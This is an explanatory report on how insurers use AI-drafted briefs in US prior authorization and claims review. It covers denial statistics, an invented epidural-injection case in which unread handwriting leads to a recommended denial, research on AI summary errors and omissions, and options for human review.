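# AI-drafted briefs in health coverage decisions: the risk of automated denial and what human review should require

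## How a request for coverage is decided

Before paying for many of the costly services that clinicians order, health insurers in the United States check whether the patient needs the care and whether the policy covers it, and they sometimes refuse to pay. Private companies make these decisions for their own customers and for many people in the two large public programmes, Medicare (mainly for people aged 65 and over) and Medicaid (for people on low incomes).

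Insurers and public programmes increasingly use AI for part of this work. A system reads the request, summarises the medical record, looks up the rules and often recommends an answer. This AI-drafted brief goes to a reviewer, who is the nurse, physician or official deciding the request for the insurer or programme. The brief can save the reviewer a lot of reading, but it can be wrong, and a reviewer who signs a recommended denial without checking it has in effect let software refuse the care. The process for deciding requests is much older than the AI and already had problems.

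### Before, during and after care

Prior authorization is the requirement that an insurer approve a service before the patient receives it. Concurrent review happens during care, for instance when a patient is recovering in a nursing facility and the insurer decides how many more days to fund. Retrospective review happens after the hospital or clinic has submitted its bill (the claim), when the insurer decides whether to pay and how much. All three are called utilization review when the question is medical need, although federal and state rules define the term differently, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) from KFF, a research organisation that studies American health policy.

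The effect of wrongly refusing coverage depends on when the refusal comes. Before care, it leaves the patient waiting or going without. During care, it can send the patient home too early. After care, the patient has already been treated, and the dispute is over who pays.

### From the clinic to the reviewer

*Administrative AI* (2026), a Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) account of a workshop with insurers, hospitals and technology firms, includes the example of a request for 18 sessions of physical therapy where the usual guideline supports 12. Suppose the patient has just had a knee operation and the request comes from her surgeon, the treating clinician, who knows her.

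The surgeon's office must first find out whether the insurer requires prior authorization for the therapy. PHTI reports more than 5,000 procedure codes for which at least one of four large insurers requires it, but all four require it for only 3% of those codes. If authorization is required, the office sends the procedure code, the diagnosis and supporting notes. Only about 40% of these transactions are automated, and staff handle most of the others by phone or fax.

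The insurer's intake staff log the request, confirm the patient's enrolment, match names and codes to the insurer's files and check that the records have arrived. These checks are administrative, but a request can still fail because of them. At Duly Health and Care, an Illinois medical group, about 60% of the appeals it won involved missing records or confusion over documents, not a dispute about the patient's need. That figure is only a rough indication of the size of the problem, because it comes from one executive and was reported by Bloomberg and then by HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Half of Denials Get Reversed*, a newsletter article hostile to insurers.

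A complete request usually then goes to a nurse, who compares it with the coverage criteria, the written conditions a request must meet for the insurer to pay. For physical therapy, these might include a diagnosis, a measured loss of movement and a treatment plan with goals. If the record meets the criteria, the nurse can approve the request. Insurers have also long used simple decision trees to approve some requests with no person involved. In the example, the nurse can approve 12 sessions immediately. The other six go to a physician, because insurers generally leave refusals on medical grounds to physicians. The rules for some kinds of coverage also require a health professional at this stage.

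The physician has to decide whether the last six sessions are medically necessary. Roughly, care is medically necessary when the patient's condition calls for it by accepted standards of practice and its purpose is treatment rather than convenience or appearance. Insurers don't share a single binding definition. Each plan uses its own clinical guidelines and coverage rules, as PHTI notes, and two reviewers at the same plan can read one rule differently. The choice of criteria can determine the decision. Federal inspectors found that 13% of the requests denied by Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that deliver Medicare, met the criteria of original Medicare, the government-run programme, according to WTOP News' *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (2026). Since 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have not been allowed to be more restrictive than original Medicare.

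An insurer can also refuse a service because the policy excludes it altogether, however badly the patient needs it. Lawyers and regulators treat such a refusal as an administrative decision, and the protections around medical review do not always apply to it.

In a contested case, the physician reviewer may speak with the treating clinician, which the industry calls peer-to-peer review. This conversation is informal but important, because it is often the only chance for someone who has examined the patient to answer a question that the record leaves open.

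If the reviewer still approves only 12 sessions, the insurer has made an adverse determination ("denial" for short), which is a decision to deny, shorten or reduce requested care. A partial approval therefore counts as a denial of the rest.

The insurer sends the patient and the clinic a notice with the decision, the reason and how to appeal. A 2024 federal rule requires the Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans it covers to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days. Most decisions come sooner, with a median of about one day for standard requests in 2025, according to a KFF analysis of 14 insurers reported by MedCity News (2026).

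### The appeal ladder

The first step is an internal appeal, in which the patient, or a clinician on her behalf, asks the insurer to look again, often with fuller records or a letter explaining why the standard guideline does not fit her case. In Medicare Advantage, this is officially called a reconsideration. If the insurer stands by its refusal, people with private coverage can seek external review, in which an organisation independent of the plan decides. Medicare and Medicaid have their own appeal rules.

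Appealing a denial takes stamina. The Los Angeles Times article *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) describes the case of Amy Smith, a Kentucky teacher with a rare bile duct cancer. Her insurer paid for extensive tests to see whether she could have a liver transplant, but refused more than once to cover the transplant after her doctors approved it. She finally won approval with help from a company that uses AI to write appeal letters, and she received the liver in May 2026.

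Most people who are denied coverage never appeal. Many do not know that they can. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) says that patients also struggle to understand denial letters.

### How many requests, denials and appeals

The fullest public count of prior authorization decisions comes from Medicare Advantage, which covered more than 34 million people in 2025. Nearly all of them need prior authorization for at least some services. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) uses data that these insurers must report to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the program.

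In 2024 the insurers decided 52.8 million requests, about 1.7 for each person enrolled. They denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part, and 73% of those denials were in full. Patients and clinicians appealed 11.5% of the denials to the insurer, which reversed its decision at least partly in 80.7% of the appeals. That is roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, compared with some 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. The high overturn rate does not prove that the first decisions were wrong on the evidence the insurers had at the time, because some of the original requests may have lacked the necessary documents.

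A denial rate by itself is a poor measure of how strict an insurer is. Elevance denied 4.2% of requests and UnitedHealth 12.8%, but Elevance handled three requests per enrollee and UnitedHealth only one. An insurer that requires approval for fewer services may deny a larger share of requests because the ones it reviews are more doubtful. Traditional Medicare fits that pattern. It requires prior authorization for only a short list of services, including several that are often cosmetic, and it denied 22.9% of about 628,000 requests in fiscal year 2024.

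Insurers in most federally overseen programmes must now post their own denial rates each year for medical services other than prescription drugs. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* collects the first set, for 2025, from the largest companies. They denied 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid managed care and 18% in the plans that people buy on the federal insurance marketplace, according to MedCity News. The earlier 7.7% figure covers different insurers and different requests, so the step to 12% does not show a one-year surge. A Bloomberg analysis of five large insurers' 2025 figures, which the Los Angeles Times carried, found that patients won about half of their appeals across Medicare, Medicaid and marketplace plans.

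Neither set of figures records whether AI was involved in a decision, so nobody can tell from the denial rates what effect AI had. Harm after a denial is easier to document. Carroll (2025), in a presentation to state insurance legislators, cites a KFF survey of patients whose insurer had denied a claim. Of these patients, 26% reported significant delays in treatment, 24% could not get the recommended care, and 24% said their health declined. The patients reported these outcomes themselves, and the survey did not establish how many of the denials were mistaken.

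### Why insurers review and why both sides automate

Insurers have serious reasons to check requests for coverage. They point to overtreatment, which by one estimate costs as much as $100 billion a year. PHTI reports an estimate that prior authorization cuts medical and drug spending by up to 5%, though those savings may include money not spent on treatment that patients needed. Unnecessary operations also expose patients to risk without benefit, and some suppliers bill for services that are worthless or that they never provided.

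A Medicare trial offers firmer support. In 2014, CMS began requiring prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips in certain states, to test whether this would save money without harming access or quality. KFF reports that the programme saved about $650 million over four years and met its conditions, and that CMS extended it nationwide. But ambulance trips are a narrow and easily abused service, and the result does not apply to cancer drugs or nursing care.

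The case for automation starts with the cost of processing requests by hand, which is an estimated $40 to $50 per round for an insurer and $20 to $30 for a clinic or hospital. One physician-owned group in Iowa keeps about 30 employees just to handle prior authorizations. Since insurers eventually approve the great majority of requests, Mello and colleagues argue that software could immediately approve those that clearly qualify and leave medical reviewers more time for the hard ones. Clinics and hospitals can use AI to find the supporting notes in a patient's record, check that a request is complete, and draft an appeal if it is denied. Patients would also wait less. More than 50 insurers promised in June 2025 to answer at least 80% of fully documented electronic requests in real time by 2027.

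The savings are uncertain. Participants at the PHTI workshop described "bot wars", in which the two sides' systems multiply the messages about a single request, and the institute found no evidence yet that the average cost falls once the price of the AI is included. Cheaper review could also lead insurers to review more requests. In a survey that Carroll cites, 61% of physicians feared that AI is raising denial rates or will do so.

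### How far insurers have gone

The best survey of insurers' AI use comes from regulators in sixteen states. Working through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), they sent it out on 31 October 2024 and asked for answers by 22 January 2025. They required answers from companies with more than $250 million in health premiums in 2023 or a significant market share in one of the states (Humphreys, 2025, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*). Of the 93 insurers that took part, 78 (84%) used AI for some purpose. The regulators defined AI broadly, including older statistical models such as regressions as well as language models.

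Mello and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 37% of insurers used AI for prior authorization and 44% used it to decide claims. Those percentages match the counts in NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* only if they include companies that planned to start using AI within a year as well as those already using it.

| Area of work | AI already in use | Planned within a year | Share of 93 insurers already using it | Share with plans added |
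|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 18 | 16 | 19% | 37% |
| Deciding claims | 31 | 10 | 33% | 44% |
| Utilization, severity and quality management | 42 | 10 | 45% | 56% |

If the companies kept to their plans, the higher figures describe the end of 2025 or so, and use today may well exceed them.

Of the 76 companies that sold individual plans, 52 were using, planning to use or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 of these had a system in operation. For denial, nine were at one of these stages, and four of them had a system in operation. On the face of it, insurers use AI to approve requests and leave denials to people.

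An insurer whose AI system writes the brief and whose physician signs the denial could truthfully say that it does not use AI to deny care. One company told the regulators that its staff "retain ultimate decision-making authority" over denials and, in the same reply, that it was exploring AI to summarise clinical notes. Another described software that scans medical records to determine whether they meet the clinical criteria. A reviewer in such a process may see the software's version of the patient's record first, or see only that version, and Mello and colleagues fear that this suggests an answer to the reviewer before the review begins.

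## What the AI prepares before a person sees the case

Software produces an AI-drafted brief in several steps. It turns the incoming pages into text, picks out facts, finds the coverage criteria, compares the record with them, chooses a queue for the request and writes up the result. Each step works mostly from the previous step's output, so later steps rarely recover a fact that an earlier one left out.

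Product pages give an idea of what insurers can buy. Microsoft's *Using Copilot simplify prior authorization (PA) processes* describes a scenario in which an AI agent summarises a request, checks it against the guidelines, helps staff decide whether to approve, deny or hold it, and drafts the letter. Case Health, a software company, sells an "Intake Agent" for the earlier steps, from reading the fax to choosing the queue. These are sales documents and don't show how many insurers use such products or how well the products work.

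### An invented request

The case below is invented, but the coverage criteria are real. A 71-year-old woman in Nevada has a Medicare Advantage plan. A damaged disc in her lower back presses on a nerve, causing pain down her right leg. In January 2026 she had an epidural steroid injection, which delivers anti-inflammatory medicine into the space around the spinal nerves. The pain eased for some months and then returned. In June her pain clinic asks the plan to approve a second injection and faxes 14 pages, including these five documents.

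| Document | Form | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| Request form, 4 June 2026 | Typed | Second injection in 12 months, at one level of the lower back (L4–L5), under X-ray guidance with contrast dye |
| Pain clinic note, 2 June 2026 | Typed | "Right leg pain back for five weeks, 7/10. Cannot stand long enough to cook. Good response to January injection. Continues home exercises and medication. No infection, no sign of spinal cord compression." |
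| Injection report, 14 January 2026 | Typed | "Leg pain 8/10 before procedure. Six weeks of physiotherapy and anti-inflammatories without benefit." |
| MRI report, November 2025 | Typed | Disc herniation at L4–L5, pressing on the right L5 nerve root |
| Physiotherapy note, 22 April 2026 | Handwritten and scanned, page 11 of the fax | "R leg pain 3/10 today, 2–3/10 at every visit since 21 Jan. Was 8/10 before injection. Walks 30 min, was 5." |

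In original Medicare, regional contractors write local coverage determinations, which set out when Medicare pays for a service in their area. A Medicare Advantage plan may not be stricter, so this plan has to work from the determination for Nevada. Noridian's *Epidural Steroid Injections for Pain Management (L39240)* (2026) gives the current test for a repeat injection, in force since 9 April. The record must document that the first injection brought one of two results:

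- at least 50% less pain, consistently, for at least three months; or
- at least 50% consistent improvement in the patient's ability to make previously painful movements and carry out daily activities, compared with the baseline on the same scale.

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2025) lists the other requirements under this determination and two of its counterparts elsewhere. (WISeR is a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted review in six states, not including Nevada.) The requirements include a diagnosis supported by imaging, pain severe enough to limit the patient's life, four weeks of unsuccessful conservative treatment, no more than four sessions per spinal region in 12 months, and continuing rehabilitation.

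The patient qualifies because her pain fell from 8 to 3 or lower, a reduction of at least 62.5%, and stayed there from 21 January to 22 April. The physiotherapist's note is the only document in the fax that proves this.

### From fax to findings

The AI first has to read whatever the clinic sends. In the Medicare pilot, for example, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025) requires the reviewing companies to accept requests by mail and fax as well as electronically. Software converts scanned pages into searchable text and labels each document by type. Handwriting, ticked boxes, crossings-out and table layouts can be lost in the conversion. In the invented case, the software reads the typed pages correctly but turns the physiotherapist's handwriting into fragments and files the page under "therapy, other". PHTI reports that clinics now use software to draft their justifications of medical need,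 so the insurer's system may be summarising an argument that another AI wrote.

**Extracting facts.** The software next fills in a set of fields. CMS requires every request in the pilot to state the patient's identity, the procedure and diagnosis codes, the place of service and the number of units, which are easy to extract because a form has a fixed place for each. Clinical facts are harder because they are scattered through free text. For a repeat injection, the system might look for the percentage of pain relief and how long it lasted, since contractors ask for both. CGS's *Spinal Pain Management*, a guide from the contractor whose territory includes Ohio, tells clinics to document pain relief in percentages. The physiotherapist wrote down scores and dates, so the software would have to calculate the percentage and duration even if it could read her writing. The clinic's "good response"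 contains no number, and both fields stay empty.

Information that has no field tends to get lost at this step, including a clinician's reasons and doubts. Case Health advertises 99.2% accuracy in matching codes. Even if that figure is correct, it is weak evidence that software can find a record of three months of pain relief in a handwritten note.

To find the relevant policy, the system uses the procedure code, the diagnosis, the type of plan, the patient's location and the date. It retrieves a policy document, or a few passages from one, and sets all other policies aside. It is easy to pick the wrong one. CMS's *0119-Epidural Steroid Injection* (2018), an audit notice to which newer references have since been added, lists eight separate local determinations on epidural injections from seven contractors. Companies that review requests also have their own criteria. Cohere Health's *Cohere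 Medical Policy* (2024) requires two months of relief before a repeat injection, while Medicare's test for pain requires three. A patient whose pain eased for ten weeks would meet Cohere's criterion but fail Medicare's.

It also matters which version of a policy the AI uses. Until April, Noridian's determination required improvement in either pain or function to last three months. In the new wording, the three months seem to apply only to pain. A patient who moved far more easily, but only for six weeks, would have failed the old test and might pass the new one. CMS's guide for the pilot still carried the older test in March. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), CMS has since issued a version 6.0 that changes the documentation requirements for these injections. An insurer that never updates the policies in its system will produce briefs that cite a real document but apply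 an outdated rule.

**Marking the criteria.** The system now compares the extracted facts with the policy and marks each criterion as met, unmet or undocumented. "Unmet" should mean that the record shows the patient does not meet the criterion, for instance because the relief lasted only three weeks. "Undocumented" should mean that the system found no evidence either way. This can happen because nobody recorded the fact, because the clinic recorded it but did not send the page, or because the page arrived but the software could not read it. The right response is to ask the treating clinician in the first case, request the page in the second, and open the fax in the third. A single label does not show which case applies, how sure the system was, or whether another page contained contrary evidence.

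### Rules, language models and predictions

Three kinds of software can produce these marks, and they go about it differently.

A fixed rule is a list of explicit conditions. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026) describes a method for turning coverage documents into such rules. In its sample rule for virtual care, a service is covered if it is telemedicine, takes place in real time, uses audio and video, and reaches the patient at home rather than in a facility. A rule for the invented case could require a relief figure of at least 50 and a duration of at least three months. Such a rule always gives the same answer for the same fields, and anyone who can read it can find a mistake in it. But it cannot interpret a phrase like "good response". The method uses a language model to write the rules, so someone still has to check them against the policy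 before they are used.

A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, generates text from patterns it learned in a very large body of writing. It can interpret loose wording, and might recognise "walks 30 min, was 5" as an improvement in function. But on its own, it may rely on an inaccurate or outdated version of a policy. Developers therefore add document retrieval, in which the system searches a policy library and gives the model the passages it finds along with the patient's record.

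Campos, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis*, built a system of this type for claims that insurers might deny. They cut the policies into pieces of about 1,200 characters, with a small overlap. One search looks for exact words and codes, and another looks for passages with a similar meaning. The system takes the top 30 results from each, merges the two rankings and keeps five passages, which are all the model receives from the library for that question. Their claims were synthetic and their policies fictional, but the design shows how a criterion could be missed. At that size, CMS's requirements for epidural injections would fall into at least three pieces. If the search returned the piece on diagnosis but not the piece on repeat injections, the model would judge the request without the rule that decides it.

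A predictive model instead estimates what will probably happen to a case from what happened to similar ones. Campos and colleagues also trained a predictive model on about 79,000 synthetic claims and tested it on nearly 20,000 more. Counting partly paid claims as denied, it caught 76% of the denied claims, and 80% of the claims it flagged had been denied. Such predictions are useful to a hospital trying to avoid denials, but they do not establish whether any of the denials were right. A model trained to reproduce an insurer's past decisions will also reproduce the insurer's past mistakes. A model trained on former nursing-facility patients might estimate that a new patient will need 17 days of care. Its estimates could be good on average and still be badly wrong for someone with a complication that the data do not capture.

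Products can combine these methods. In Microsoft's scenario, the advice to approve or deny can draw on past decisions in similar cases as well as on rules and guidelines. A reviewer who sees only the recommendation cannot tell how much of it comes from the coverage criteria and how much from past decisions. If earlier reviewers often refused repeat injections because the request lacked a relief figure, those decisions will favour another refusal.

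### The finished brief and the letter

Suppose the Nevada plan's software approves a request only if it has marked every criterion as met. One request lacks documentation for a criterion, so the software routes it to a physician and drafts a recommendation. Here is an invented example of the brief.

| Criterion | Finding | Source in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis that imaging supports | Met | MRI report, clinic note |
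| Severe pain, measured on a scale | Met | 8/10 in January, 7/10 in June |
| Four weeks of conservative care without success | Met | Injection report |
| Earlier relief: 50% less pain for three months, or 50% better function | **Undocumented** | Clinic note: "good response"; no percentage or duration found |
| No more than four sessions in 12 months | Met | Request form |
| Planned level and image guidance | Met | Request form |
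| Continuing rehabilitation | Met | Clinic note |
| No infection or spinal cord compression | Met | Clinic note |

*Summary: 71-year-old with recurrent right leg pain from an L4–L5 disc herniation. Reports a good response to one earlier injection. The extent and duration of relief are not documented. Recommendation: deny. Coverage criteria for a repeat injection not established.*

Seven of the eight findings are right. The eighth accurately describes the text the model received but is wrong about the fax. The physician can't see from the table that page 11 exists or that the software failed to read it. Even the word "undocumented" has nearly disappeared from the recommendation, because the system had to reduce seven solid findings and one gap to a single answer. The system could have held the request and asked the clinic for the missing figure, which would have taken a day or two and probably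 settled the matter.

The gap is realistic. In *Medicare*, a Cohere Health help page for clinics in the Texas part of the pilot, Saidai lists a missing percentage and duration of relief among the common reasons for refusing these injections. The list does not separate cases where nobody recorded the relief from cases where it was recorded on a page that nobody read.

If the physician agrees with the recommendation, the system can draft a notice from the decision, the findings and a template. Microsoft's version adds a summary of the patient, denial codes and a translation into the patient's preferred language. In the Medicare pilot, CMS requires a refusal to contain a detailed explanation, the options for resubmitting the request and instructions for arranging to speak with a reviewer. Software can include these reliably, which benefits patients who might otherwise get only a code. But the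 notice is unlikely to mention any doubts the physician had. The Nevada patient would read that her records do not show enough relief from the first injection, even though the plan has had those records since the clinic faxed them.

### The dispute over routing

UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care, and Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*.

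Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and clinics, told TechTarget that this is technically true but leaves out how software routes requests. It approves some at once and sends the rest for closer review. In her words, "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". The software also affects how clinics prepare requests. Insurers often treat what it looks for as proprietary, so a clinic can spend time adding detail without knowing whether it will help. Ensemble's clients are on the other side of these disputes from insurers, which is a reason for caution about how often she thinks this matters. But her description of the mechanism is hard to fault, and the insurers' statement does not contradict it, since a request approved by software cannot become a denial and every denial therefore comes from the requests it did not approve.

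Insurers can reasonably reply that nurses and simple decision trees sorted requests long before language models did. If the software approves half the requests immediately and physicians judge the other half exactly as before, no patient is worse off and many get an answer sooner.

The reply holds only if the software sorts requests by medical doubt, but it may partly sort them by paperwork. PHTI's workshop participants noted that it is often unclear at submission whether a request is straightforward, because mismatched enrolment data can hide that the patient meets the clinical criteria. The Nevada patient is in the physician's queue because of poor handwriting. Patients whose clinics send faxes or have little time for documentation could end up there more often than patients with the same medical need at a well-equipped hospital. This concern is plausible, but neither side has produced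 the figures to test it.

Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, denial and overturn rates by type of service, with separate figures for requests the AI routed to reviewers and requests it did not. These figures would help but would not settle the argument. Even perfect routing would produce a higher denial rate among the requests sent to reviewers, because routing is meant to send them the doubtful ones. A better test would compare similar requests that reached physicians with and without the software's findings attached. The critics' more serious complaint is about those findings. Sending a request to a physician does the patient little harm if the file doesn't recommend a decision, but in the invented case the file already recommends refusal when the physician opens it.

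### Four degrees of delegation

An insurer can give the AI more or less of this work. The options below are ordered from least to most influence on a denial.

**AI approves clear cases only.** Anything the software cannot approve goes to a reviewer as an ordinary request, without a summary or recommendation. The main argument for this approach is that most mistakes waste money rather than deny care. If the software wrongly approves an injection, the plan pays for a treatment it could have refused, though the patient may also undergo a procedure she didn't need. If it fails to approve a valid request, a person still decides. The approach is also fast. Kim, Brown and Anderson (2026), in *How agentic AI is reshaping health plan operations*, describe systems that recommend approval in under 90 seconds when a request meets the criteria. Two of the three work for Optum, which sells consulting on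 such systems. Sutter reports a 92% success rate, with answers within an hour, for a system her company runs with a national insurer. That system covers only radiology, where requests are numerous. Reviewers also get no help with the difficult requests, which take most of their time.

**AI indexes the record without assessing it.** The software sorts, labels and dates the pages, removes duplicates and lets the reviewer jump to the page she needs. It does not summarise the patient's history or mark any criteria. For the Nevada patient, an entry reading "physiotherapy, 22 April, page 11, handwriting not readable" would have been enough to direct the physician to the right page. The reviewer spends less time searching through a fax and still reads the evidence herself. However, indexing can become judgement. Case Health's product also flags missing charts and matches requests to policies, and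 a flag that wrongly reports a record as missing can do the same damage as a wrong finding.

**AI summarises and marks the criteria.** This saves much more reading. A list that covers every criterion also makes it harder for a tired reviewer to overlook one than in an unaided review, and a finding with a page reference is quick to check. The weak point is a finding of "undocumented", which has no page to cite, so checking it properly means searching the whole file. An insurer that chooses this option should at least make the software separate facts it looked for and did not find from pages it could not read.

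**The AI recommends denial and writes the reasons.** Insurers can fairly argue that this makes decisions more consistent, helps them meet deadlines and gives patients fuller explanations, but most of the benefit is available without the recommendation. The software has already done the reading and marked the criteria by this stage, so a recommended denial probably saves the physician only a little more time. It also means she starts from an answer and a set of reasons that no clinician has yet thought through. In Microsoft's scenario, the AI drafts the letter only after the final decision, so it helps with the writing without supplying the physician's reasons in advance. But the AI also advises on denial before the decision, which is harder to justify.

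Some developers hope to go further and have AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, run the whole process. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated insurer. Guided by a handbook of 1,290 documents, an agent had to take in the request, check the policy, act as both nurse and physician reviewer, and issue the decision. The best of 30 combinations of model and supporting software completed 41.3% of the insurer's tasks correctly on a single attempt. An agent failed a task if any required part was wrong, so the 59% failure rate is not the rate of wrong coverage decisions. Stronger models have also appeared since the test in May 2026. Still, even the best combination made at least one error in most tasks. As with the invented fax, an agent in the simulation could not go back and correct a step once it had passed the case on.

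## How a brief goes wrong and how to detect it

A faulty brief can be as clear and orderly as a sound one, so a checker can rarely find its problems without comparing it with something else. A single page of the record may expose an invented statement, but finding a missing fact can require reading the whole record. Slanted wording and patterns the AI learned from past denials may not be visible in any single case.

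Researchers have measured most of these errors, but usually in related tasks such as summarising hospital notes, writing letters for clinics or preparing asylum files. None of the studies below tested briefs that an insurer had used to deny care, so their results suggest which errors to look for but not how common they are in insurers' briefs.

### Inventions and distortions

A language model writes what is likely to come next, and a likely statement can be false. Developers call such a false statement a hallucination. In medical summaries, it often differs only slightly from the record. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* covers 31 AI summaries of calls about heart attack patients. Several times, the software reported a drug as given when the doctor on the phone had only considered it or had it ready. *Comparing artificial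 intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a summary that attributed a doctor's decision to increase a diabetes drug to the patient's worsening condition. In fact, the patient had tolerated the first dose well, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test.

A small wording error in a brief can decide a coverage request, because the criteria often depend on which treatments a patient has tried and in what order. If the brief changes "discussed physiotherapy" to "completed physiotherapy", the plan may pay for something it could have refused. Changing "consider stopping" to "stopped" makes it look as if the patient gave up a treatment she had to continue.

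To check a claim in a brief, a reviewer has to find the source passage and read it with the lines around it. Software can do part of this. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for checking medical bills. The model must copy out the words that support or contradict each item, and the program rejects the finding if none of the quoted words appear in the record. This confirms that at least some of the quoted words are in the record, but a person still has to judge whether they support the finding.

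The passage should also come from the original notes, not the clinic's covering letter, which may contain errors. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which researchers planted a false laboratory value, physical sign or diagnosis in the input. The models accepted the false detail and reasoned from it in 50% to 82% of cases.

Without planted errors, inventions are much rarer. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The clinicians found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of these inventions serious enough to affect the patient's care. At that rate, more than a third of 30-sentence briefs would contain at least one invention if errors fell at random. But when clinicians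 compared AI and human summaries of simulated primary care records, they found about as many inaccuracies in the human summaries (12) as in the AI ones (11).

The best evidence from insurance paperwork is also favourable. For *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) wrote 45 fictional cases across five specialties and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a letter requesting the treatment in each. The models averaged between 11.69 and 11.98 out of 12 for accuracy, argument and presentation, and reproduced diagnoses, doses and earlier treatments with almost no errors. Awan and Raza confirmed no clinical hallucinations in the 135 letters, though they checked every clinical detail by hand in only five of them.

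The letters were weaker on administrative detail. GPT-4o never included a billing code, and the other two models included one in about half of their letters. Only Claude stated how long the authorization should last, in 12 of 45 letters. An insurer may reject or delay a sound request that lacks these details. The gaps should be easy to fix, since clinics already hold most of this information in other systems.

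The test shows that a model can write an accurate letter when given the right facts, but it shows little about briefs that recommend denial. The prompt contained a complete, tidy history, so the models never had to find a fact in a poor scan or notice a missing page. Awan and Raza also withheld the insurer's criteria to see whether the models could anticipate them, whereas a brief has to apply those criteria correctly. Most importantly, every letter had to ask for the treatment, so the test cannot show how often the models would recommend a wrongful denial.

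### An outdated or wrong policy

A brief can describe the patient accurately but apply the wrong rule. Policies on the same treatment use similar wording, so a search based on meaning alone could return an Ohio rule for a New York Medicaid patient. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) labels each document by state and programme, so a search can exclude Ohio rules before comparing wording.

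A brief could link to the current coverage policy and still be wrong, because the model's reasoning could follow the previous version. Mello and colleagues warn that training data may not reflect recent policy changes.

A reviewer can check a single brief by comparing the policy's number, version and dates in force with the patient's plan and the date of service. An insurer can test the whole system by submitting the same request with dates on either side of a rule change. In the fictional fee schedule that Hölter and colleagues used, the limit on blood draws rises from two to three on 1 January 2025, so a bill for three draws should fail on 31 December and pass the next day. Their program uses ordinary code, not the language model, to find the right version, and evaluates the case only if exactly one version fits the date.

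The British government has tried AI policy search on similar work. Asylum caseworkers read an applicant's interview and look up official notes on conditions in the country the person fled, much as an insurance reviewer reads a medical record and looks up coverage rules. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool for each task. In the policy search trial, 50 caseworkers used the tool and 30 did not. The tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case, and users reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries.

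Those are users' opinions, however, and a caseworker may not know what a plausible answer has left out. The Home Office therefore designed the tool so that caseworkers still have to open the full policy note. An insurer could easily copy that rule, at least for the one or two criteria a denial depends on.

### A fact left out

Every summary leaves things out, so whether an omission is an error depends on the question the reader has to answer. Suppose a woman is recovering from a broken hip in a nursing facility, and her insurer must decide whether to pay for another week. The brief correctly reports that she can walk 30 metres with a frame and manages her own medicines, but it omits a night nurse's note that she fell on the way to the bathroom on Tuesday. The fall might be a minor detail in a summary of her whole stay, but it matters a great deal in deciding whether she can safely go home.

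Omissions are harder to notice than inventions because the reviewer has no statement to check. If a brief invents a fall, the reviewer can check the patient's notes and find no record of it. If the brief leaves out a real fall, every statement in it may still be true and have an accurate page reference. To find the omission, the reviewer has to read the rest of the record, which is the work the brief was supposed to save. Checking 20 statements might take a few minutes, while reading 200 pages takes most of an afternoon.

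Omissions also seem to be more common. Asgari and colleagues found an omission rate of 3.45%, more than twice their rate for inventions. The doctors who assessed the 31 call summaries mentioned missing details more often than inaccuracies, not counting unsupported inferences. They also often praised the software for filtering out irrelevant talk, so a longer summary is not necessarily better.

Some of the evidence is more reassuring. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested two older models on 100 emergency visits and found that they invented and omitted information, but the average error had little potential to cause harm. In the comparison on primary care records, clinicians rated the AI summary above the human one in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it kept important information. But a reviewer who has only the file cannot make up for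 a missing detail by asking the patient, as a treating clinician often can, and one missing measurement may be enough for a denial.

The Home Office's other trial tested summaries of asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Caseworkers with the summaries spent an average of 23 minutes less reviewing transcripts, a 32% reduction. A spot check found decisions of similar quality with and without the tool.

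That last result comes from summaries that specialists had screened. They read every summary before the caseworkers saw it and removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. An insurer that sends briefs straight to reviewers would not have that protection. Even after this screening, 23% of the 26 caseworkers who answered the survey after the first phase were not fully confident in the information. Some also complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript a fact came from. The designers had left references out to keep the trial simple.

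Both tools were in use by June 2026, according to Alsherif and Deen's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026). *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that opposes the tools, notes that nobody outside the department knows how the 9% error rate varied by nationality, language or complexity of case. Such a breakdown matters equally for insurers, because an average error rate of 9% could conceal a much higher rate for patients with long histories or records from several hospitals.

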